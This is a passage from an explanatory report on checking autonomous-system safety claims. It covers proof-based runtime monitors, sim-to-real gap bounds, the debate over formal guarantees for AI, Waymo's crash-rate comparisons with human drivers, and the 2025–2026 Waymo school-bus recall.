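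The 2024 method also assumes that the same command in the same state always has the same result. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026), by the same researchers, drops that assumption. They had tested a controller from the earlier method on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, in Gazebo, a robot simulator with random noise in its sensors and motors. The robot hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 runs from one starting point. The new method repeats each comparison 1,000 times and puts an upper bound on the difference between the model's prediction and the simulator's average result. With a controller designed this way, the TurtleBot had no collisions in 1,000 runs from the same point.

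The new guarantee, which holds with about 96% probability for the TurtleBot, covers only the average path, so individual runs can still fail. For example, if a robot clears a wall by 10 centimetres on average, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, it will hit the wall in about 16% of runs. Sangeerth and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave guarantees for individual paths to future work.

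The published figures are also hard to reconcile with the guarantee. The TurtleBot can move at most 1 centimetre in a 0.01-second step, yet the stated limit allows an error of about 11 centimetres per step. No controller could steer around obstacles if errors that large kept pushing the robot towards them. The 1,000 clean runs are therefore better evidence for this controller than for the method's guarantee.

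No published work has tested these functions on hardware. The 2024 and 2026 papers compare a simple model with a simulator, as does *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* (Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2025), which uses a neural network for γ. All of their guarantees therefore apply only in simulation. To be practical on a physical robot, the method would have to use far fewer samples. Taken literally, the 2026 settings for the TurtleBot require millions of states, 441 commands in each state and 1,000 repeats of each command, or more than a trillion short runs.

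### Checking each step against a proof

A limit that was correct before operation can become wrong once brakes wear or the road gets wet. A *runtime monitor* is software that checks during operation whether a requirement or an assumption still holds. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives such a monitor from a safety proof. Engineers first model the controller and the physics, then use proof software to show that no run of the model can break the safety requirement. ModelPlex turns the model into a formula about two successive sets of measurements. The formula is true if some run of the model could lead from the first set to the second, in which case the proof covers that step. Otherwise, the proof no longer applies, and the monitor starts a fallback, such as stopping the robot. Engineers do the slow work of proving in advance, so the robot only has to do some arithmetic at each step.

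The monitor checks both the controller and the physics. Before a command reaches the motors, the monitor checks that the model permits it, and can replace an unsafe command. After the next measurement, it checks that the machine moved as the model predicts. The check on commands is useful for robots controlled by neural networks, because the network itself does not have to be verified.

*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a slow robot in a corridor. The robot may drive until the next check only if its distance from the wall is at least its top speed multiplied by the time between checks. Otherwise it has to stop. The model assumes the robot can stop instantly, which is accurate enough for a slow robot with strong brakes.

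A faster robot such as the D2 needs room to brake. Suppose it is approaching a parked van. It may continue at its present speed only if

d ≥ vT + v² / 2b

where *d* is the gap to the van, *v* is the robot's speed, *T* is the time until the next check and *b* is the least braking that the model assumes. At 2 metres per second, with a check every 0.1 seconds and braking of at least 2 m/s², the gap has to be at least 1.2 metres.

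| Gap to the van | Command from the neural network | Monitor's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | Continue at 2 m/s | Allows it |
| 1.3 m | Continue at 2 m/s | Allows it |
| 1.1 m | Continue at 2 m/s | Rejects it and brakes |

The D2 takes 1 metre to stop, so it ends up 10 centimetres from the van. A monitor that only checked for contact would have reacted too late to prevent a collision.

Now suppose that wet leaves reduce the braking to 1 m/s². According to the model, the D2 should slow to 1.8 metres per second or less after 0.1 seconds of braking. The measured speed is 1.9, so the monitor detects the problem at the first opportunity. But the fallback is to brake, which the robot is already doing, so the detection doesn't change the outcome. The robot now needs 2 metres to stop, and it hits the van at about 1.3 metres per second.

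Mitsch and Platzer say that a fallback can guarantee safety only if the real machine departs from the model by a limited amount and engineers have left enough room for that departure. If the D2's engineers had assumed braking of 1 m/s² from the start, the robot would have begun to brake when the gap fell below 2.2 metres and stopped in time. But it would also have kept twice the distance on dry roads.

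*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a controller that, at every step, computes a backup plan for reaching a set of states in which the machine can recover. If a monitor detects that the machine's estimate of its own state has become unreliable, the controller follows the latest backup plan. The proof that a backup plan is always available assumes that the monitor detects every such fault.

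The monitor is software too, and could have bugs. Bohrer and colleagues therefore translated it into machine code with a proof for each stage, including the effects of rounding, and evaluated the result on an off-the-shelf robot. The things they list that a user still has to trust include about 12,000 lines of code at the core of two proof programs, and the assumption that the unproven controller can't overwrite the monitor's memory. *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (2019) recommends keeping the monitor and the fallback simple. It also points out that one proof can often serve many robots, because engineers can leave quantities such as the delay between checks as variables.

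### Sensor error and hidden quantities

The braking rule uses the true gap to the van, but the robot only has a measurement of it. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) therefore assumes that the true gap is the shortest the sensor's error allows. If the D2's rangefinder can be wrong by 10 centimetres, the robot has to start braking 10 centimetres earlier.

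The check on the physics is harder because it compares two imprecise measurements with the model. The monitor in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) accepts a pair of measurements if some true values within the sensor's error would fit the model. In the paper's example, an aircraft measures another aircraft's constant speed with a sensor that can be off by up to 0.1 units. Two successive readings can then differ by up to 0.2 even if nothing is wrong, so readings that rise by 0.15 every time pass each check, however far they drift.

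The solution is to keep track of which true values are still possible:

| Reading | True speeds that fit this reading | True speeds that fit all readings so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.50 to 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 to 0.85 | None, so the monitor raises an alarm |

A monitor that compared only the last two readings would have accepted the third, because 0.60 and 0.75 differ by less than 0.2.

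The same idea works for quantities the robot can't measure at all, such as how much its wheels slip. The monitor checks whether any amount of slip within the permitted range would explain the measured movement. If so, it accepts the step, even though the actual amount is unknown.

Mitsch and Platzer tested these monitors in simulation. With perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. For a water tank with sensor error, 94% of the steps that the monitor accepted fit the model, and it accepted 93% of all the steps that fit. A wrongly accepted step isn't necessarily dangerous, because the controller keeps a margin for sensor error.

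False alarms can still cause a robot to fail in traffic. Suppose the D2's monitor makes ten checks a second during a 20-second crossing, and 1 check in 10,000 gives a false alarm. If each alarm leaves the robot standing in the road for more than 30 seconds, it will fail in about 2% of crossings, 20 times the limit in its claim. The tester therefore has to run the physical trials with the monitor switched on.

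### Estimating whether a proof's assumptions hold

Sometimes the measurements aren't enough to determine whether an assumption holds, but they can still show how likely it is. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) built monitors that estimate this probability. They used two simulated systems with neural-network controllers: an underpowered car that has to climb a hill within a time limit, and an underwater vehicle that has to stay within sensor range of a pipeline.

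For each system, the team had a proof of safety that relied on two assumptions. The first was that the system's state lay in the region the proof covered (for the car, its starting state and sensor noise). The second was that its recent behaviour matched the model, which would be false if the hill was steeper than expected or one of the vehicle's fins was stuck. A separate monitor estimated the probability that each assumption held. The team calibrated the monitors on past runs, so that an assumption given a probability of 80% should hold about 80% of the time. The simplest way to combine the two probabilities is to multiply them, so 90% confidence in each assumption gives 81% confidence in the proof.

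| | Car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated runs | 2,002 | 194 |
| Chance of a safe outcome when an assumption was false | 18% | 6% |
| Ranking score of the state monitor | 70% | 80% |
| Ranking score of the behaviour monitor | 67% | 66% |
| Ranking score of the two multiplied | 78% | 82% |
| Largest overconfidence of the two multiplied | 18 points | 18 points |

The ranking score is the chance that a monitor assigns higher confidence to a case that ends safely than to one that doesn't. Guessing would score 50%. Combining the monitors worked better than using either alone, but the combination still ranked about one in five pairs wrongly.

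The second row of the table shows that a system usually failed when an assumption was false, so monitoring the assumptions was informative. If the proofs had covered only a few of the situations in which the systems were safe, most alarms would have been needless.

Overconfidence is the more serious problem for safety. When Ruchkin and colleagues grouped the combined predictions by confidence level, the stated confidence in the worst group was about 18 percentage points above the actual rate of safe outcomes. They then recalibrated the monitors to penalise overconfidence more heavily. This worked for the underwater vehicle but hardly changed the result for the car. The car's behaviour monitor became more cautious on average, but less cautious in predictions of 90% or more, the ones an operator would be most likely to trust. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors as an early warning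 rather than as the final judgement on safety.

### What no monitor can detect

A monitor can miss a danger if its measurements are wrong. Suppose the D2's rangefinder always reads 30 centimetres too far. As the robot approaches the van, each reading falls by the amount the model predicts, so every check passes and the robot drives into the van. Mitsch and Platzer's proofs exclude this case by assuming that the sensors stay within their stated error. A second sensor of a different type could reveal the offset, unless the same fault affects both. If the D2's cameras don't detect a pedestrian, a monitor that uses the same cameras won't either.

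A monitor also can't respond to something the model leaves out until it affects a measurement. If the model assumes that parked vans never change, it doesn't account for a driver suddenly opening a door, and the first reading that doesn't fit the model may come when the door is already in the robot's path. Similarly, measurements of a robot moving at constant speed don't show whether its brakes will work. The D2 could test them gently before each crossing, but that would only show that they worked on that patch of pavement.

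Finally, a monitor can't detect that the requirement is wrong. If the proof shows only that the D2 will never hit a vehicle, the D2 can stop in front of a bus, stay there, and still pass every check.

### The dispute over proofs about the physical world

Proposals to use proofs for much more powerful AI systems have widened the dispute over these limits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed that AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees. Each guarantee would need a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, and a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects. A *verifier* would then produce a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. ModelPlex starts from the same kind of proof, but for a single robot or vehicle.

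Andrew Dickson objected in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that no model of the world is good enough for this. Proofs are about symbols and rules, but physics, chemistry and biology don't have a complete set of rules from which a computer could work out what will happen in a street or a human body. Even with such rules, measuring the starting conditions accurately enough would be very hard. Dickson concluded that people should be extremely sceptical of claims that proofs will soon provide strong guarantees against major threats from AI.

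One reply is that an incomplete model can still support a guarantee if its assumptions are cautious. The D2's braking rule uses a single number for the brakes, the least braking the robot can count on. It doesn't describe tyres, leaves or rain, but it works whenever the real braking is at least that strong. A guarantee can also be a limit on the probability of harm rather than a promise of no harm, and the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues allows for this.

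Another reply is that testing needs models too. Mitsch and Platzer argue that without a model, neither tests nor proofs establish anything beyond the cases tested. The statistical bounds in earlier sections also rely on a model, since they assume independent trials and a constant failure rate.

These replies are convincing for the D2's brakes, but much less so for the threats that concerned Dickson. Engineers can measure braking on hundreds of streets and choose a cautious limit, but nobody has comparable measurements of how a new molecule would affect people, or of everything an advanced AI system might do. Mitsch and Platzer accept that guarantees are impossible if the real system can depart from the model without limit. The disagreement is therefore about whether anyone can measure a limit on that departure, and the answer can differ from one claim to the next.

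Even when such a limit exists, a proof doesn't remove the need for physical evidence. If the proof is correct, the D2 can collide only when an assumption is false. To use the proof to show that it collides in fewer than 1 in 1,000 crossings, the tester has to show that an assumption is false in fewer than 1 in 1,000. With 95% confidence, that takes 2,995 crossings without a false assumption, the same number as a test that counts collisions. A proof reduces the work when the assumptions are easier to test than the crossings. For example, a crew can test the brakes on wet leaves hundreds of times a day without waiting for a van to appear.

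More recent proposals give proofs a narrower role. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda for machines that use large neural networks, such as language models. Engineers would use proofs for the parts of a machine whose correct behaviour they can specify, and tests to look for failures in the whole system. During operation, a monitor would watch the neural network and switch control to a simpler, verified controller when necessary. The machine's internal description of its surroundings would include its uncertainty, and components would report "unknown" when their assumptions failed.

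Taking this approach means accepting much of Dickson's objection, since it doesn't treat the machine's picture of the world as reliable. The research agenda includes the problem of how to make sure that such a picture matches the world closely enough.

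## Comparing a deployed fleet with human drivers

Driverless taxis provide the largest body of field evidence on any autonomous system. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody behind the wheel by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company's published comparison with human drivers implies these numbers of crashes:

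| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Anyone is injured | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An airbag deploys in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Injury crash involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury crash involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

The second column is an estimate, because nobody can observe the crashes that human drivers would have had on the same trips. Most disputes about the comparison are about how to make this estimate.

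### Building the human benchmark

A comparison must first count the same kinds of crash for the fleet and for human drivers. American companies must report their automated vehicles' crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) under its Standing General Order, which for years covered almost any contact. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of those Waymo has reported changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Statistics on human drivers come from police reports, which omit most collisions this minor. Waymo therefore compares outcomes that are recorded in both sources, such as an injury or an airbag deployment.

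The fleet and human crash rates must also use the same unit. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A fleet's records count every fleet car that crashes, so its crash rate should be compared with the number of human-driven vehicles that crash per mile. In 2022, American police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the first figure would make a fleet that was as safe as human drivers look nearly 80% worse.

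Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car or the car was legally parked, because police data don't count vehicles in those situations either. If a Waymo stops suddenly and two cars behind it collide with each other, the comparison leaves out the crash, as it would for a human driver.

Waymo compares its fleet with human drivers using crash and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways, so that the roads, vehicles and area match.

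NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Dividing the police-reported rate for human drivers by 0.68 to correct for this raises the benchmark from 2.56 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate is 0.67, which is 82% lower than the corrected benchmark and 74% lower than the uncorrected one. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes with serious injuries or airbag deployments. If people fail to report some of those crashes, the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

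The last step adjusts the human benchmark for where the fleet drives. Waymo divides each city into small map cells and weights the human crash rate in each cell by that cell's share of the fleet's miles, as the D2's tester did with each class of crossing. Suppose people crash 6 times per million miles in a city's centre and 2 times in its suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. The human average for the city is then 2.8. A taxi fleet that does 70% of its driving in the centre should be compared with a benchmark of 4.8. If the fleet crashes 3 times per million miles, its crash rate is 7% above the city average but 38% below the adjusted benchmark.

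This weighting misses some differences. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the human mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for the time of day. If its taxis do more of their driving at night than other cars do, the benchmark is too low.

### How certain is the reduction?

Waymo's 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on only three crashes. For that count, the two-sided exact Poisson interval described earlier runs from 0.6 to 8.8 expected crashes. That is 1% to 15% of the 58 expected from human drivers, so the reduction is between about 85% and 99%.

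That calculation treats the 58 as exact. Chance errors in the benchmark are small because it comes from billions of miles. Waymo shows that once the human data cover more than about 100 million miles, adding more hardly changes the interval. But the interval doesn't account for mistakes in how the benchmark was constructed. If the true human rate were half as high, the reduction would be between 70% and 98%.

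The count of three could also rise, because Waymo takes the severity of these crashes from police reports and marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. If three such crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90%, with an interval from 77% to 96%.

Results for single cities are much less certain. The intervals below again treat the benchmark as exact.

| City | Miles (millions) | Serious crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
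|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 9.5 | 1 | 90% | 41% to almost 100% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 33 | 2 | 94% | 78% to 99% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10 | 0 | 100% | 63% to 100% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0 | 100% | 3% more crashes to 100% fewer |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0 | 100% | 94% more crashes to 100% fewer |

Atlanta's 100% is the weakest result in the table because human drivers would have about a 15% chance of covering the same distance without a serious crash.

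*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is the peer-reviewed version of the comparison. It covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 and divides crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, with an interval from 87% to 99%. Waymo's cars did not do significantly worse than people in any of the eleven types, although that is weak evidence for types with few crashes.

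The figures to June 2026 follow the same pattern. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 expected from human drivers. The difference was much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 against an expected 169, and these now make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes. A car has less control over being hit from behind than over hitting the vehicle ahead.

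### The RAVE checklist

Each step above involves choices that could favour one side. In January 2024, researchers from companies, insurers and universities met in Washington to agree on good practice. The result was Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues (2024), *RAVE Checklist*, short for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation. Its fifteen authors include employees of Waymo and its former rival Cruise. It makes fifteen recommendations in three groups:

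| Group | What researchers should do |
|---|---|
| Quality and validity | Match the crash and mileage data on both sides; aim for accuracy, but underestimate the automated system's safety where bias remains; prefer outcomes they can measure directly; transform the data where direct measurements say too little; quantify the uncertainty |
| Transparency | Cite all data; describe both data sets; describe the deployment; document each step of the analysis so that others can repeat it; state the limitations |
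| Interpretation | Build on earlier research; ask a specific question; draw only the conclusions that the design supports; be cautious about applying results for minor crashes to severe ones; report crashes per mile |

The final recommendation matters even though miles per crash contain the same information, because equal differences in miles per crash can correspond to different reductions in crashes. Suppose one fleet drives 1 million miles per crash, against 750,000 for human drivers in its area, and another drives 500,000, against 250,000. Both fleets drive 250,000 more miles per crash than the human drivers, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

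The checklist doesn't prescribe data or methods, so two studies can follow it and reach different results. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) similarly argues that dividing crashes by miles solves a central problem with raw crash counts, but that the comparison still depends on the quality of its benchmark.

### An outside study

In July 2026, three researchers supported by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research organisation funded by car insurers, published their own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes to the human figures, whereas Teoh and colleagues removed from the automated figures the crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported.

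| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Reports to NHTSA by all companies, July 2021 to December 2024 | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, after removing duplicates | 977 |
| Real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged and a usable description | 736 |
| Crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police | 159 |
| Crashes from the previous row that involved Waymo | 89 |
| Waymo crashes with no human driver in the car | 64 |

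For the fourth row, three researchers read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known name on its side. They always counted crashes in which an airbag deployed, but usually left out those in which a person complained of pain and then left the scene. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases until they did.

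These judgements are subjective, but some evidence supports them. Company reports mentioned police involvement in 68% of the crashes the researchers classed as reportable, 42% of the doubtful ones and 16% of the rest.

Waymo's 64 crashes occurred over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate of 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 crashes per million miles, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with an interval from 60% to 75%.

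The result depends heavily on which crashes are counted. Waymo had 372 driverless crashes before the researchers applied the police test, and counting all of them would have put its rate 83% above the human rate. The 64 crashes left after the test include 39 doubtful cases, which Teoh and colleagues counted against Waymo to be cautious. Counting only the 25 clear cases would have put Waymo's rate 88% below the human rate.

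Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was about 4% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. The exact interval for Austin runs from 87% lower to 3.7 times as high. San Francisco's figure is also uncertain, with an interval from 4% to 58% lower.

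In the study, Waymo's cars also ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, though that difference could be due to chance. The researchers judged that a Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes.

### Why the two comparisons differ

Waymo's 82% and the IIHS study's 68% differ mostly because they count different crashes. The 82% is for injury crashes, while the 68% also includes crashes that only damaged property. For injury crashes, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 81%. The two methods therefore produce almost the same result, even though they treat unreported crashes in opposite ways. Seven of the 64 crashes had an unknown severity, but even if all seven had caused injuries, the reduction would have been about 72%.

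San Francisco is harder to reconcile. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there, and the IIHS data imply 76%. The human benchmarks explain much of the difference:

| City | Waymo's benchmark (injury crashes per million miles) | The same before correcting for unreported crashes | IIHS benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.44 |
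| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.28 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the benchmarks agree closely once the correction is removed, but in San Francisco, Waymo's is more than three times as high as Teoh and colleagues'. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, although Waymo's driverless cars then stayed roughly within San Francisco County. Waymo's benchmark gives most weight to the streets where its cars drive most.

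The narrower benchmark is better for estimating how people would have done on the same streets. But it requires human mileage for small areas, and Teoh and colleagues chose the wider area partly because more detailed mileage would have required further assumptions. With the IIHS benchmark for San Francisco, corrected for unreported crashes, Waymo's 90% reduction would become about 64%. The cars would still look much safer than human drivers, but how much safer they look in that city depends on the benchmark.

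Even with freeways excluded, the IIHS study compares driving on different mixes of roads. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The researchers couldn't adjust for this because human mileage by speed limit was not available.

### What the mileage shows about deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately because, it says, it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result. The IIHS data give a rough idea of the distance needed. On ordinary roads in the four urban areas, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles.

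| Fatal crashes in Waymo's record | Upper end of the exact 95% interval | Clearly below the six expected? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7 | Yes |
| 1 | 5.6 | Yes |
| 2 | 7.2 | No |
| 3 | 8.8 | No |

Waymo's count of serious crashes includes fatal ones, so at most three of the crashes in that count were fatal. The fleet has now driven enough miles to show a lower death rate than that of human drivers, but only if it is very safe and also lucky. It would need to have had no more than one fatal crash. A fleet with an 80% lower risk of fatal crashes than human drivers would have a 66% chance of that, and a fleet with half the human risk would have a 20% chance.

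The 95% reduction in serious crashes may not extend to deaths. The RAVE checklist advises caution in extrapolating from milder crashes to more severe ones because their causes can differ. The same problem arises in predicting crashes from near misses.

Waymo also cites a study in which it reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced a human driver with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they come from a simulator and have the limits described earlier.

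### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's employees led the peer-reviewed studies and chose the outcomes, so it is reasonable to ask whether the company's interests influenced the results. Waymo replies that anyone can download its mileage, the federal report number of each crash and the data behind the benchmark, then repeat the calculation. The IIHS study is more reassuring because its researchers made their own choices. But most of its data came from Waymo, including the crash reports and mileage, and two of the researchers had worked on the RAVE checklist with Waymo staff. Even if Waymo had overstated its mileage by 10%, the reduction in injury crashes would be 80% instead of 82%.

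Another complaint is that the average human driver is too easy a benchmark, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues accept that beating this benchmark doesn't make a fleet "safe". They consider it equally legitimate to compare the cars with how people actually drive and with how people could drive. To calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers, Waymo would need to know how many miles they drive, and nobody has that figure. If such drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would be 64% lower than theirs.

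Insurance claims allow a stricter comparison. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied about 25 million miles driven by Waymo's fleet. The fleet had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving recent car models.

Waymo's cars can also send requests to remote staff for help interpreting an unusual situation, so the crash rate describes the cars and the staff together. Waymo replies that this assistance has always been part of its design and that an outside auditor has examined the programme. That is a good answer for passengers, who use the service as a whole, but it doesn't show how the cars would perform with fewer remote staff or slower replies. A claim about the fleet should therefore treat remote assistance as part of the system, like the software version.

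Waymo's comparison excludes freeways because its driverless cars have driven only a limited distance on them. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, 22% of human drivers' reported crashes happened on interstates and freeways. Waymo's taxis now use these roads, so the published reductions don't cover everywhere the cars go. The November 2026 recall concerned closed freeway lanes.

A driverless taxi often travels empty, which lowers its injury figures because there are fewer people to injure. Of the 64 Waymo crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. Of those 31, 81% caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with someone in the car. But airbags deploy whether or not a Waymo is occupied, and airbag crashes have also fallen, by 82%, so empty seats can't explain most of the improvement.

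Robotaxis could also increase the amount of traffic. Waymo uses the wrong calculation when it argues that crashes would rise overall only if its service increased total driving by more than 80%, which it considers unrealistic. With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, a robotaxi would have to drive more than 5.6 miles for each human-driven mile it replaced before injury crashes increased. If the passenger would otherwise have walked or taken a train, the trip adds some risk of a road crash from the first mile. The effect on public safety therefore depends on which journeys the taxis replace, and crash rates don't measure that.

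Finally, a crash rate leaves out other kinds of harm. A taxi can block a fire engine, or pass a stopped school bus as in the recall covered in the next section, without hitting anything. Waymo points out that its data include any crash in which another vehicle hits a taxi stopped in the road. The data don't include the delay to the fire engine. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs Road Incident Taxonomy* proposes seven categories of event for monitoring automated vehicles, including collisions, near-collisions and breaches of road rules. Under such a scheme, a fleet would need a separate claim for each kind of harm, just as the D2's claim counts a robot that gets stuck.

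### What outsiders can check

The federal reporting order is the only national source of crash data on self-driving vehicles, and it covers every company that operates them. NHTSA introduced it in 2021 mainly to find defects and enforce recalls. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 raised the damage threshold closer to the one for police reports, which should remove many trivial incidents. Because of this change, analysts can't directly compare counts of all reported crashes from before and after that date.

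According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), it is impossible to know how often vehicles from companies other than Waymo crash, because companies don't have to report their mileage. In the IIHS sample, Cruise had 41 driverless crashes that a person might have reported to the police and Waymo had 64, but the researchers couldn't calculate a rate for Cruise. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crashes per million miles in San Francisco and found that Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often than human ride-hail drivers, while Cruise's crashed significantly more often. So a good record for one company is not evidence about another, even in the same city.

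Researchers can compare the mix of crashes even without mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for every company in the federal data. If a fleet reduces one type of crash more than crashes overall, that type becomes a smaller share of its total. The paper's results are consistent with Waymo's reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes. But shares can't show whether a fleet is safe. Suppose two fleets each drive 10 million miles, and one has 10 crashes while the other has 100. A tenth of each fleet's crashes could happen at intersections, even though the second fleet crashes ten times as often.

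The reports can be incomplete. Nearly all the crash descriptions that Teoh and colleagues read had passages blacked out, and some companies had removed the whole text. Reporting also relies on companies to describe their own failures. In 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. NHTSA later announced a consent order with Cruise because the company had not fully reported the crash.

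Teoh and colleagues recommend changing the order so that each crash has one main record. The record should state whether the software, a person in the car or a remote operator was driving just before impact, and it should grade injuries on the same scale as police reports. They also recommend requiring companies to report their miles by month and location, with driverless and supervised driving listed separately. They don't think their own method can continue for long, because three people had to read every description and the number of crashes grows with the fleets.

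## Checking the claim again after an update or a move

Waymo's 271.3 million driverless miles come from many software releases, most of which the company has since replaced. A passenger rides with one release in one city, and that release may do poorly at something earlier releases did well. A move to a new city or a change of season can also make an old figure wrong. The D2's claim therefore covers only software version 4.2 in the Harbour district, in daylight and on dry streets. If any of these conditions changes, somebody has to decide how much of the old evidence still counts.

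### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo stopped for one, then drove round the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and past the stop arm. NHTSA opened a federal investigation on 17 October with the notice *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), reasoning that a fleet driving about two million miles a week had probably had similar incidents before.

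Austin's school district then checked its buses' stop-arm camera video and found many more. None of its bus drivers had reported a case, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. By 24 November the district had documented 19 violations, and NHTSA's head of defect investigations asked Waymo in an email (Topka, 2025, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*) whether it had a fix and planned a recall.

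In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the problem to a software update dated 20 August 2025, which changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After the update, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on. The update reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and on 10 December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

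The Austin district's count of violations rose from 20 in early December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, to 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. At least one of the later cases had a different cause. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026 and asked a remote assistant whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers passed the same bus during that stop.

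On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency's filing as saying that "a majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

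A query can lead to a demand for another recall, but it is not a finding that the fix failed. The fact that most incidents came after the fix shows that violations continued, but not how often they happened. Suppose taxis had passed 20 buses in the two months before the fix and 30 in the six months after it. Most of the incidents would have come after the fix, yet the monthly rate would have halved. NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders can't calculate the actual rates. Some news reports also confuse the timing. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) dates all 19 Austin violations after the update, but the district's lawyer wrote on 20 November that five had come after 5 November, when the installation began.

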